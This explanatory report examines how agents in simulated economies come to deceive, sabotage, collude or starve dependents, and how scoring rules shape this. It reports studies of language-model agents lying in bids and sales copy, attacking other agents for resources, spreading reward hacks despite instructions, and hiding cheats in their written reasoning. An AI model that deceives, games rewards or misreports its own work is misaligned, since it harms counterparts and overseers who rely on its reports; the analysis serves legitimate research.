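# How agents in simulated economies learn to exploit others, and how scoring shapes what they learn

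## What a simulated economy is and what counts as exploitation

A simulated economy is a computer model in which several programs, called agents, make economic decisions, such as what to produce, what to charge or whom to trade with. Each decision changes the conditions that the other agents face. Economists have built such models for decades to study how the choices of many households and firms produce prices, growth and business cycles. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now also build them to train their systems and to see how those systems behave in business.

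Whoever builds the simulation usually gives each agent a score. An agent can earn a high score by making something people want and selling it for less. It can also earn one by sabotaging a rival, starving the population it governs or leaving its waste for a neighbour to clean up. A researcher who reads only the scores may not notice the damage.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, searched the literature from 1950 to April 2026 and counted 737 papers in which economic outcomes arise from agents interacting over time. The number of papers rose sharply around 2024 and 2025. Most of these economies have no contact with real money. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another, and they distinguish sandboxes by how easily events inside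 them can affect the human economy. An experiment with play money is nearly sealed off from the human economy.

### The parts of a simulation

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of how well a language model can run a business, has most of the parts of a simulated economy in a simple form. The model is the agent, the program that observes the simulation and chooses actions in it. Its resources are a starting balance of $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and whatever stock it buys. Its actions include finding suppliers, writing to them, setting prices and moving goods from storage into the machine. The run ends after one simulated year, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

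An agent's payoff is what it gains or loses inside the simulation, such as money or goods. Its score is the number or rank by which the designer judges it, and may leave out parts of the payoff. For example, Andon Labs counts only a vending agent's bank balance on the last day of the year, so drinks left in the storeroom have value but add nothing to the score. A bank balance is an absolute score, which depends only on the agent's own results. A relative score, such as a market share or a rank, falls when rivals do better.

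With more than one agent, the designer also has to write interaction rules, which set what agents can do to one another and who bears the consequences. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the same test, several agents run machines at one location and may trade with each other. Other simulations permit much more. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents share a fishery. Each round they choose how many fish to catch, discuss rules, write those rules as short programs and vote on them. The agents can penalise excessive catches, move resources from one member to another, or remove a member from the group.

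A simulated economy runs in steps. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle formally. At each step, every agent receives a private and incomplete view of the economy's current state. It then picks an action using its policy, the rule that turns what it sees into what it does. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the next state, usually with some chance involved, and the cycle repeats until the ending condition is met. Mathematicians call this structure a partially observable Markov game. It is "partially observable" because each agent's view is incomplete, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

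*ABIDES-Economist* (2024), a simulator with learning households and firms, uses the same structure and writes down what each agent is after. At every step the agent receives a reward R, and it tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R₀ + βR₁ + β²R₂ + … up to the final step.

The discount factor β, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of rewards that arrive later. At β = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. An agent with a much lower β has little reason to spare a fishery it will need next year.

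The order of moves within a step also matters, because it settles who knows what. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built an online market where sellers first list their goods and buyers then choose among them. A buyer sees the advertised quality and learns the true quality only after paying. Setting aside the guarantees that some listings carry, the payoffs are:

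- seller's profit = price of the advertised quality − cost of producing the true quality
- buyer's gain = value of the true quality − price of the advertised quality

The seller's income depends on what it claims and its costs depend on what it makes, so under these formulas it can profit by lying.

### Three kinds of agent

A reinforcement learner begins without a useful strategy, tries actions and shifts towards those that brought reward. It doesn't need to know any of the economy's rules. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, the agents had to explore to discover which behaviour brought reward.

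A prompted language model reads a description of its role, situation and goal, then writes its next action. It doesn't need training on that particular economy, and the description often includes how it will be scored. For example, Andon Labs tells its vending agent in the prompt that it will be judged by its final bank balance.

The remaining kind of agent follows a fixed strategy that a programmer wrote or that evolved. To evolve strategies, a computer keeps a population of them, copies the successful ones with small changes and discards the rest. The kinds can also be combined, as when researchers evolve the prompts of language models in an experiment described below.

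### Best response and Nash equilibrium

In a shared economy, the value of an action depends on what the other agents do. An agent's best response is the strategy with the highest payoff for it, given the other agents' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Suppose two shops buy a drink for $1 and can charge either $3.00 or $2.50. Customers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match. Ten people a day will buy at $3.00, and twelve will buy at $2.50. If both shops charge $3.00, each earns $10 a day. A shop that cuts its price alone earns $18 and leaves the other with nothing. If both cut, each earns $9. Charging $2.50 is therefore each shop's best response whatever the other charges, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge $2.50.

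Both shops would still earn more if they both charged $3.00. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes it as a game in which mutual cooperation yields a higher joint payoff than mutual defection, but each player has an individual reason to defect. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for the players but good for others, as it is here for the people buying drinks.

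Agents in a simulation do not always reach an equilibrium. In *The AI Economist* (2020), agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each agent looks for a policy that best responds to the policies of the others. Because the others are learning too, a policy that was the best response at one point may later be a poor one.

### What makes a strategy exploitative

A strategy is exploitative if it raises an agent's score by making rivals, dependents or third parties worse off without a larger gain to the whole. Checking the last condition requires adding up everyone's gains and losses. Nobody can do this reliably for a real economy, but the designer of a simulation can read every payoff from the log. The designer must still judge whom to include in the sum and how much a unit of welfare is worth in money.

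A seller in the online market might make a low-quality item and advertise it as high quality. Compared with listing the same item honestly at a lower price, the seller gains the difference between the two prices and the buyer loses the same amount. The economy as a whole gains nothing, so the lie is exploitative if the designer scores profit.

Rivals are agents that compete for the same customers, land or rank. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses a board game in which each player's blocks stand for polluting industry, green industry and military power, and other blocks stand for a biosphere that all players share. A player left with no industry after an attack is out of the game.

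Dependents are simulated people whose welfare an agent controls, such as its citizens, workers or customers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studies an extreme case, in which one agent has the formal right to seize everything left in a pool the whole group relies on.

Third parties are those the agent neither competes with nor is responsible for. Harm to them is a form of externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who chose it. In *MemeEconomy* (Arman, 2026), language-model agents invested in internet memes and chose which communities to aim them at. A simulated struggle for economic survival raised the rate of harmful choices by an average of 15 percentage points across ten models. Such choices were already common without that pressure, so the survival incentive can explain only part of the harm.

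Several agents can also exploit others together. Collusion is coordination among competitors that raises their profits at the expense of customers. If the two drinks shops agree to hold their prices at $3.00, their joint profit rises from $18 to $20. The ten people who still buy pay $5 more in total, and two others go without a drink.

### Competition, incompetence, bugs and specification gaming

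Many actions in a simulation hurt somebody without being exploitation. Ordinary competition is the most common case. A producer that finds a cheaper way to make its goods hurts its rivals by taking their customers, but buyers pay less. The simple price cut in the drinks example also passes the test. When only one shop drops its price to $2.50, its rival loses $10. The shop that cut its price gains $8, existing customers save $5, and two more people can afford a drink, so the gains total at least $13.

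Incompetence harms the agent itself. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the predecessor of the test described above, reports runs that broke down because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot what it had ordered. An agent can also harm others while losing money itself. The sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) undercut one another until they were charging less than each unit had cost them, which ruined their rivals' businesses as well as their own. By contrast, in another problem in the same study, a single agent sells through many fake identities and stands to profit from the deception. Pricing below cost can also become exploitation if a seller survives the price war and then raises its prices because its rivals are gone. A simulation that ends before the price increase would show only the losses.

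Shared resources produce the same ambiguity. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that most failures in GovSim, a widely used simulation of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, came from models that could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. Agents that fished a lake empty may look greedy, but their own catch collapsed along with everyone else's.

A false statement may likewise be a mistake or a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts it as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at that moment, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. By the same standard, asking a supplier for a low price is normal negotiation, but inventing a rival quote to get one is not.

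Software bugs are faults in the simulation or its tools. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a contest between two teams of agents in which a faulty tool stopped them from breaking blocks. One team diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, while several agents on the other concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. A poor result under those conditions is weak evidence about anyone's strategy. But if an agent discovers a bug and uses it to empty a rival's account, its strategy is exploitative.

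Specification gaming means satisfying the literal wording of a stated objective while defeating its purpose. Suppose a designer scores a governor by the number of citizens on its list of people fed, and the governor enters each name twice. The score doubles, but this isn't exploitation, because nobody eats less. Specification gaming and exploitation overlap when the shortcut harms someone, for instance if the governor lists the names and keeps the food.

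In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty language-model agents answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds and earned a fixed sum for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, they paid for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. The simulation removed bankrupt agents and replaced them with altered copies of the prompts of profitable ones. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Pilgrim and colleagues hesitate to call this specification gaming, even though paying for wrong answers looks like a clear case of a badly specified objective, because no agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. The change came from selection among prompts. For the same reason, this report defines exploitation by what a strategy does to the score and to other people's payoffs, regardless of intent. An agent can follow such a strategy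 without knowing that it is harmful.

### The two-territory game

A small invented game makes these distinctions easier to calculate with. Two agents each govern a territory with a population. Each agent starts a round with 10 units of money and makes two choices, without seeing what the other has chosen:

- Feed the population or starve it. Feeding costs 4 units and gives that population 10 units of welfare. A starved population has a welfare of 0.
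- Dump waste or dispose of it properly. Dumping saves the dumper 2 units and costs the other territory 3.

The treasury is the money that remains at the end of the round. The starting 10 units already allow for proper disposal, so dumping adds 2 to the dumper's treasury. In symbols, an agent's treasury is

10 − 4f + 2d − 3d′

where f is 1 if the agent feeds its people, d is 1 if it dumps, and d′ is 1 if the other agent dumps. Each is 0 otherwise.

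| The agent's own choices | Treasury if the other does not dump | Treasury if the other dumps | Welfare of its population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, do not dump | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Feed, dump | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Starve, do not dump | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Starve, dump | 12 | 9 | 0 |

If both agents feed their people and neither dumps, each treasury ends at 10 − 4 = 6 and each population's welfare is 10. If both starve their people and dump, each treasury ends at 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 and each population's welfare is 0. Each agent ends up 3 units richer in the second case because it saves 4 units by not buying food and loses 1 unit when both dump.

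Dumping saves 2 units of money and destroys 3, so it fails the test of a larger gain to the whole. Starvation saves 4 units of money but removes 10 units of welfare, so the result depends on how much welfare is judged to be worth. The whole loses if a unit of welfare is worth more than 0.4 units of money.

The game is far simpler than any real economy, but other experiments are often simple too. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic studies with language-model agents are often limited to two-agent markets with fixed procedures. The game also has payoffs but no score yet. The designer might score an agent by its treasury, by its lead over the other territory or by some mixture of money and welfare. Starving the population is an exploitative strategy only if it raises the agent's score.

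## How agents come upon exploitative strategies

If the designer of the two-territory game scores each agent by its treasury alone, starving the population and dumping waste is the best response, as anyone can see from the payoff table. Many agents never see such a table but can still arrive at the strategy. They may find it by trial and error, inherit it from a successful predecessor, write it into their own instructions after a loss, or learn it by training on what won before. They may also work it out from a description of the game or copy a neighbour.

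### Trial and error under reward

A reinforcement learner in the two-territory game would try each of the four combinations of choices many times and shift towards the one that paid best. Against an opponent that dumps in half the rounds, the average treasuries are:

- feed, do not dump: 4.5
- feed, dump: 6.5
- starve, do not dump: 8.5
- starve, dump: 10.5

The learner settles on the last combination without representing that one of its actions concerns food. The reward doesn't include the population's welfare, so welfare doesn't affect what the learner learns.

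Strategies that take several steps are much harder to find this way. A common exploration method, ε-greedy, picks the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all available actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, any particular action that doesn't look best comes up once in 40 choices. A scheme that needs five such actions in a row comes up about once in 100 million attempts. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that the chance of finding a particular new sequence falls exponentially with its length. An agent that explores this way will quickly find a harmful one-action shortcut, but it may never find a fraud that takes weeks of preparation.

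Designers decide what counts as a single action, and in the 2022 DeepMind study that choice determined whether the agents learned to trade. In the study's environment, Fruit Market, agents move around a spatial world where they produce goods, exchange them and consume the ones they prefer. The agents differ in their tastes and abilities, so they could gain from trade, but they begin with random settings and don't know what their actions do. They did not learn to trade when the environment offered only general actions, such as dropping an item or giving it to another agent. An agent gains nothing by giving fruit away until the recipient has learned to give something back, and the recipient can't learn that until somebody gives. The agents learned to trade consistently after the researchers added an action that swaps both items simultaneously once both agents have agreed.

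Once the agents were trading, production, consumption and prices largely moved as textbook economics predicts when the researchers changed supply or demand. In some versions of the environment, prices also came to vary by location, depending on which goods were abundant there. Some agents then learned to buy goods where they were cheap and carry them to sell where they were expensive, which economists call arbitrage. This strategy was profitable only because other agents' trading had already created the price differences.

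Arbitrage isn't exploitative, since both partners agree to each swap and the goods move to where they are scarce. But harmful strategies can also depend on what other agents learn first. An agent cannot profit from robbing warehouses until others have learned to fill them, so a short simulation may end before robbery becomes profitable. Robbery also needs no partner. If the rules make it a single action while honest exchange takes several, a learner should come across robbery first. Through trial and error, pricing algorithms can also learn to collude, and simulated taxpayers can learn to avoid tax.

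### Selection of successful agents

Selection can spread a strategy through a population even if no individual learns anything, because it changes the mix of agents. In a population of governors who play the two-territory game without dumping waste, those that feed their people finish each round with 6 units and those that starve them finish with 10. If the simulation keeps replacing the poorest governors with copies of the richest, starvation spreads, even if the first governor to use it chose it at random.

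In the arithmetic market built by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents did not know the payment rule and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could come upon exploitative strategies only through selection. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions that come before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. One version of the market also charged agents 1 unit for every token they wrote. The average answer in the first round took 309 tokens, so an agent at that average lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth. To replace a bankrupt agent, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, picked at random.

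By round 25, the average answer took 160 tokens. At that rate, an agent still lost money, but it could last seventeen rounds. By then, the prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

Accuracy fell along with length because the model multiplies five-digit numbers more accurately when it writes out its working. Across all agents, the correlation between tokens written and accuracy was 0.82. Biologists call characteristics that vary together correlated traits, and selection on one also shifts the other. The market priced only tokens, but selection for shorter answers also lowered accuracy.

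Pilgrim and colleagues also ran two comparisons. In one, a market where tokens were free and each wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other had no money, and the simulation replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. This suggests that rewriting a prompt tends by itself to encourage agents to write out more of their working. If so, the token market lowered accuracy even though rewriting prompts tends to raise it.

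The market has no simulated customer, but by the end, anyone paying for the answers would have received a wrong one nine times out of ten. The design is deliberately simple, with a single model and no trade or conversation between agents. It shows that selection alone can produce this result, but does not estimate how often it would do so in a more complex economy.

Similar mechanisms can improve a population of agents. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the right to take the next step on a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward from the task. An agent therefore earns money by leaving the work in a state that the next agent will pay to take over. Bankrupt agents disappear, and wealthy ones serve as models for new prompts. On a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9%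 to 57.0% in the best run, while the average across runs was 43.9%. The money in this economy came from solving problems, whereas agents in the token market received the same amount for wrong answers as for right ones.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also revise its own instructions. After playing a session, it reads the record, writes down a lesson and changes the instructions to reflect it. The underlying model stays the same, but the next session starts with the revised instructions.

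Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested this in a simulated bidding contest. Each of their 50 scenarios has a client with a job to offer and two bidders. Each bidder has a private profile of its true abilities, limits, costs and timelines. The client sees only the bidders' claims and picks a winner. An auditor then compares the claims with the profiles and counts the falsehoods. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, and Ying and colleagues report that its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators. After one session, the bidder under test reviewed everything it and its opponent had done and revised its instructions once.

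The results below come from the version in which the prompt neither permitted nor mentioned deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after revision | Turns containing a falsehood, before → after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
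| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

Between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood before any revision, and revision made the lies more frequent. Ying and colleagues nevertheless describe deception as emerging spontaneously. A single revision by a single agent also cannot establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common.

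It is also unclear how much of the gain in contracts came from lying. The agent had seen its opponent's bid before it revised its own instructions, and that alone could help it write a better offer. In another version, the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, and Gemini won every contract, but the bids still contained false claims. The share of turns with a falsehood fell to about 40%, yet the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, compared with fewer than four after unsteered revision.

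The better evidence that deception has an advantage comes from a test in which Ying and colleagues took strategies revised in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Qwen won all nine contracts after revision steered towards deception, and six (67%) after revision steered towards honesty. An exaggeration can be reused with almost any client because, unlike an honest bid, it doesn't have to match what the bidder can actually do for that client. However, the two results differ by only three contracts.

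### Fine-tuning on competitive success

Fine-tuning adjusts the numerical weights that determine what a model writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used it to make the writing of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, more popular with an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and twenty simulated readers with different personal backgrounds commented on them and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou discarded the less popular version and trained the model to produce texts like the more popular one. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

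The trained models did slightly better than their untrained versions, beating them between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the task and the method. El and Zou tested this with people in one case, and the participants also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

False and inflammatory statements became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model sold a watch case as soft silicone, though silicone appeared nowhere in the product description. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, reflects a rise in Qwen's rate from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The one exception was Llama, whose rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

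The study's summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point advantage raised Llama's misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

The link between lying and winning almost disappears in Qwen's sales pitches. Simple training on winning pitches left its success rate practically unchanged, at 50.1%, while misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, about five more pitches per thousand, so the false claims cannot have done much to win customers. Training on winners reinforces everything the winning texts have in common, including features that did not help them win, much as selection for short answers reduced accuracy. Under the definition of exploitation used so far, a lie that gains the seller nothing is harmful but is not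 an exploitative strategy.

### Reasoning from the prompt

A language model can also find a harmful strategy before it receives any reward, by reasoning from the description in its prompt. Long schemes are hard to find by trial and error, but a model can plan five steps ahead from the rules alone. It can do this even without a score, because it may infer an unstated goal from the description.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. The prompt lists what an agent can do, including giving energy to others and killing them to take their energy. It sets no goal and includes no instruction to survive.

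In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about twenty steps, and taking the other's energy would roughly double that. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude-3.5-Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials.

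Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but all the rates are multiples of one-sixth, and the standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials. When they added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate dropped to 16.7%, or one trial in six. Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate stayed at 50%. In the results table, Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate drops to zero under the game wording, but the text of the paper describes the opposite.

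The effect of scarcity is harder to quantify. In a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini-2.5-Flash also attacked at times. Masumori and Ikegami give no attack percentages for these conditions, so their figures don't show how much of the violence was due to hunger. In the two-agent trials, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash did, which does not fit their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

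They interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. A more modest reading is that the prompt starts a story by mentioning death, low energy and killing as a way to get more energy, and a model trained on human stories simply continues it. GPT-4o's change of behaviour after a single added sentence fits this second reading fairly well.

Differences between models also appear in longer simulations. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports on five simulated towns that the startup behind the Emergence World platform planned to run for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents, scarce resources and the same laws against theft, deception and the destruction of property. One model ran all the agents in each of four towns:

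- Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no crimes, and all ten agents survived.
- Gemini 3 Flash had 683 crimes over the 15 days.
- Grok 4.1 Fast had 183 crimes, and the whole population was dead within four days.
- GPT-5-mini had two crimes, but the run ended after seven days because the agents neglected their own survival.

The fifth town mixed models from different companies and had more than 350 crimes, according to heise's *Research simulation*. The Gemini and Grok towns differed less than their totals suggest, since both averaged about 46 crimes a day while they lasted. GPT-5-mini's low count isn't evidence of good government, because its agents forgot to keep themselves alive.

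*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's launch post, claims that agents' behaviour drifts over time and that models influence one another when they share a world. Both claims are plausible, and the hundreds of crimes in a mixed-model town are consistent with the second. But the company is reporting on its own product, and it ran each arrangement only once. A single run can't show whether the Grok town would have lasted the full 15 days if it had started with a different first theft. The crime count also doesn't distinguish crimes that enriched the offender from crimes that benefited no one.

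### Copying from other agents

Once one agent has found a profitable strategy, others can copy it if they can see what that agent did and have some sign that it worked. In the two-territory game, a governor learning alone might need dozens of rounds to discover that starving its people is profitable, but a governor that can see its neighbour's accounts needs only one round.

Clark's *Import AI 472* describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents were told not to cheat while working on mathematics problems. One agent found a shortcut, which spread through a shared library in under half an hour. Some agents that had at first held back adopted it when they saw honest work losing out, while others refused and protested. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the researchers had not set out to test for cheating. The episode is therefore a case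 study and does not measure how often agents cheat.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines the same kind of spread experimentally, in teams of agents that solve programming problems. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The study reports that it arises without prompting and is highly contagious. It proposes that a team's shared record may act as a group norm, in which case agents should cheat most when they see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. These are coding teams, not economies, but a market with a public ranking also lets agents see both a strategy and its result.

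Because agents copy one another, the number who exploit others is also a poor guide to how many discovered the strategy themselves. If ten governors starve their people, perhaps only one worked out that doing so benefits the governor, and the other nine copied it.

### Intent and stated reasons

A designer who finds a harmful strategy will usually want to know why the agent adopted it, and can easily look in the reasoning that a language model writes down. In the token market, that reasoning could not have contained the answer. An agent prompted to stay silent was following an instruction, and no agent knew that the instruction was there because earlier agents with longer answers had gone bankrupt. Selection can favour a strategy without any agent intending it, so even a completely honest account from an agent can leave out the cause of its behaviour.

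Where agents do form intentions, their accounts are sometimes informative. In the bidding contest, Gemini's notes from unsteered revision contained an explicit decision to deceive in 80% of turns. When Ying and colleagues later asked the agents to judge their own statements, the agents identified every falsehood the auditor had found. Revision steered towards deception made the agents more deceptive and also worse at recognising their own falsehoods, with Gemini recognising only 67% of them and Qwen 70%.

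Training can affect a model's reasoning directly. El and Zou trained their models on the winning texts and the reasoning that preceded them. The simulated readers never saw that reasoning, so whether training reinforced it depended on how well the text did, not on whether the reasoning accurately described how the model wrote the text.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that agents submitted code containing a cheat, while their written reasoning left it out or presented it as a legitimate precaution. The model could still recognise such code as cheating, but it made excuses when the code was its own. An admission in an agent's reasoning is therefore useful, but the lack of one is little help in judging whether the agent has cheated.

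## Scores that compare an agent with its rivals

Under an absolute score, an agent gains from harming a rival only if it captures some of what the rival loses, as money, goods or customers. A rival's loss raises a relative score by itself, so the agent may do harm that brings it no money or even costs it money.

Designers still have good reasons to use relative scores. A final balance of $5,000 is hard to judge without knowing how generous the economy was, and comparing agents that faced the same conditions cancels out the luck they shared. Murphy (2026) also argues in *Agent Island* that language models eventually reach the top of any fixed test, which then no longer distinguishes them, whereas a new model can always beat the current leader in a contest with a single winner.

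### When harming a rival pays

A simple relative score subtracts some part of the rivals' average payoff:

score = own payoff − λ × average payoff of the n − 1 rivals

Here n is the number of agents and λ (lambda) is the weight the designer puts on the comparison. If λ is 0, the score is absolute. If λ is 1 and there are two agents, the score is the agent's lead over the other.

Suppose an act costs the agent c and costs one rival h. The agent's own payoff falls by c. The rivals' total falls by h, so their average falls by h/(n − 1), and the agent's score changes by −c + λh/(n − 1). The act therefore pays when

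λh/(n − 1) > c.

If λ = 1, an act that lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 unit and a rival's by 3 raises the agent's score by 2 when there are two agents. With four agents, the rivals' average falls by only 1, so the agent's score does not change. With ten, its score falls by two-thirds of a unit. The motive to attack a particular rival weakens as the number of agents grows, because the gain from that rival's loss is shared among all the others.

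An act that takes h from every rival lowers their average by h, however many rivals there are, so it raises the agent's score whenever λh is greater than c. A larger simulation therefore weakens the motive to burn down one competitor's warehouse but not the motive to poison a river that every competitor uses.

In the two-territory game, dumping saves 2 units and costs the other territory 3, so it is worth 2 to an agent scored by its treasury and 5 to an agent scored by its lead. If a new fee made dumping 3 units more expensive, the agent scored by its treasury would stop, because it would lose 1 unit each time, but the agent scored by its lead would still gain 2. Starving the population is worth 4 under either score, because it doesn't affect the other territory's treasury.

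The same arithmetic discourages helpful acts. If a trade brings an agent g and its partner b, the agent's score changes by g − λb/(n − 1). With two agents and λ = 1, an agent should refuse a trade that would bring it 3 units and its partner 5, because its score would fall by 2. At λ = 1 the scores of all the agents always add up to zero, because each agent's payoff is added to its own score and subtracted, in equal shares, from the others' scores. A designer who reads only the scores can't tell a well-run economy from a badly run one, since two governors who feed their people and dispose of their waste both have a lead of 0, and so do two who starve their people and dump their waste.

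Market share follows a slightly different rule. If an agent sells x and its rivals together sell y, its share is x/(x + y). An act that costs the agent c in sales and its rivals h raises that share when

h/y > c/x,

or in words, when the rivals lose a larger fraction of their sales than the agent loses of its own. An agent with 80 of the 100 units sold in a market can give up nearly 4 units to take 1 away from its rivals and still increase its share. An agent with 20 can give up less than a quarter of a unit. Scoring by market share thus gives the strongest motive for harm to the largest agent, which is probably also the one best able to inflict it.

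### Ranks and single winners

A rank score depends only on the order of the agents, so it rewards harm that improves an agent's place, however large the losses. For example, three agents might have treasuries of 10, 9 and 2, and the second might spend 6 units to make the first lose 8, which leaves treasuries of 2, 3 and 2. This lowers the second agent's average-rival score with λ = 1, because the agent loses 6 and its rivals' average falls by only 4. It improves the agent's rank score, because the agent moves from second place to first, even though the economy loses 14 of its 21 units.

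On the other hand, harm that doesn't change the ranking earns nothing. In the two-territory game, a governor whose neighbour feeds its people and doesn't dump can feed its own people, dump its waste and win by 8 to 3. Starving its people as well would raise its treasury to 12 without improving its place. A score based on the size of the lead would reward this extra harm. The restraint depends on the leader knowing that its lead is safe, so an agent that can't see its rivals' accounts may starve its people just in case.

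A winner-take-all score counts only first place, so an agent that is far behind has nothing to lose and may as well risk everything to sabotage the leader. A larger prize also makes sabotage more worthwhile. Suppose two colleagues compete for a promotion that pays 60 more than their present job, and sabotage would raise one colleague's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The sabotage is worth 6 to that colleague. If the promotion paid only 20 more, the sabotage would be worth 2. The labour economist Edward Lazear argued in 1989 that a firm may do better with narrower pay gaps where workers can sabotage one another.

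Agent Island is a winner-take-all game modelled on the television programme *Survivor*. Seven language models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. A player has to help remove rivals to win, but it also needs their votes, and Murphy points out that an aggressive player risks alienating them. The game has no separate measure of harm, so it can't show whether letting eliminated players choose the winner makes players gentler.

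When only the winner is rewarded, each game yields less information about the other six players, and Murphy acknowledges that estimates of skill take longer to settle. Over 999 games, GPT-5.5 was the clear leader, winning 68 of the 152 it played. But a finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get a vote from a model by the same provider than from a model by another provider, so a player's place depends partly on who else is in the game.

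### Two firms and their customers

Relative scores can also be good for people outside the contest. Consider a market with two firms that make the same product and choose how much of it to produce. The more they make in total, the lower the price:

price = cost of one unit + 12 − total output

Each unit therefore brings a profit of 12 minus total output. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. With this price rule, it equals half the square of total output. The outcome depends on what each firm tries to maximise.

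| What each firm maximises | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms' joint profit | 3 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Its own profit | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Its own profit minus the rival's | 6 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The first row is a cartel. Two firms that make 3 units each earn 6 on every unit. Either firm alone could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by increasing its output to 4.5, so the agreement is unstable if they meet only once. To maximize its own profit, a firm subtracts its rival's output from 12 and produces half the result. Both firms are doing this only when each makes 4 units. Both would earn more if each made 3, so absolute scorers have a lasting motive to collude. A later section describes price-setting simulations in which language models have formed cartels.

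For the last row, write q for the firm's own output and r for the rival's. The difference in profit is (12 − q − r)(q − r), which rearranges to

(12q − q²) − (12r − r²).

The firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest at q = 6, so making 6 units is best whatever the rival does. If both firms do this, the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit.

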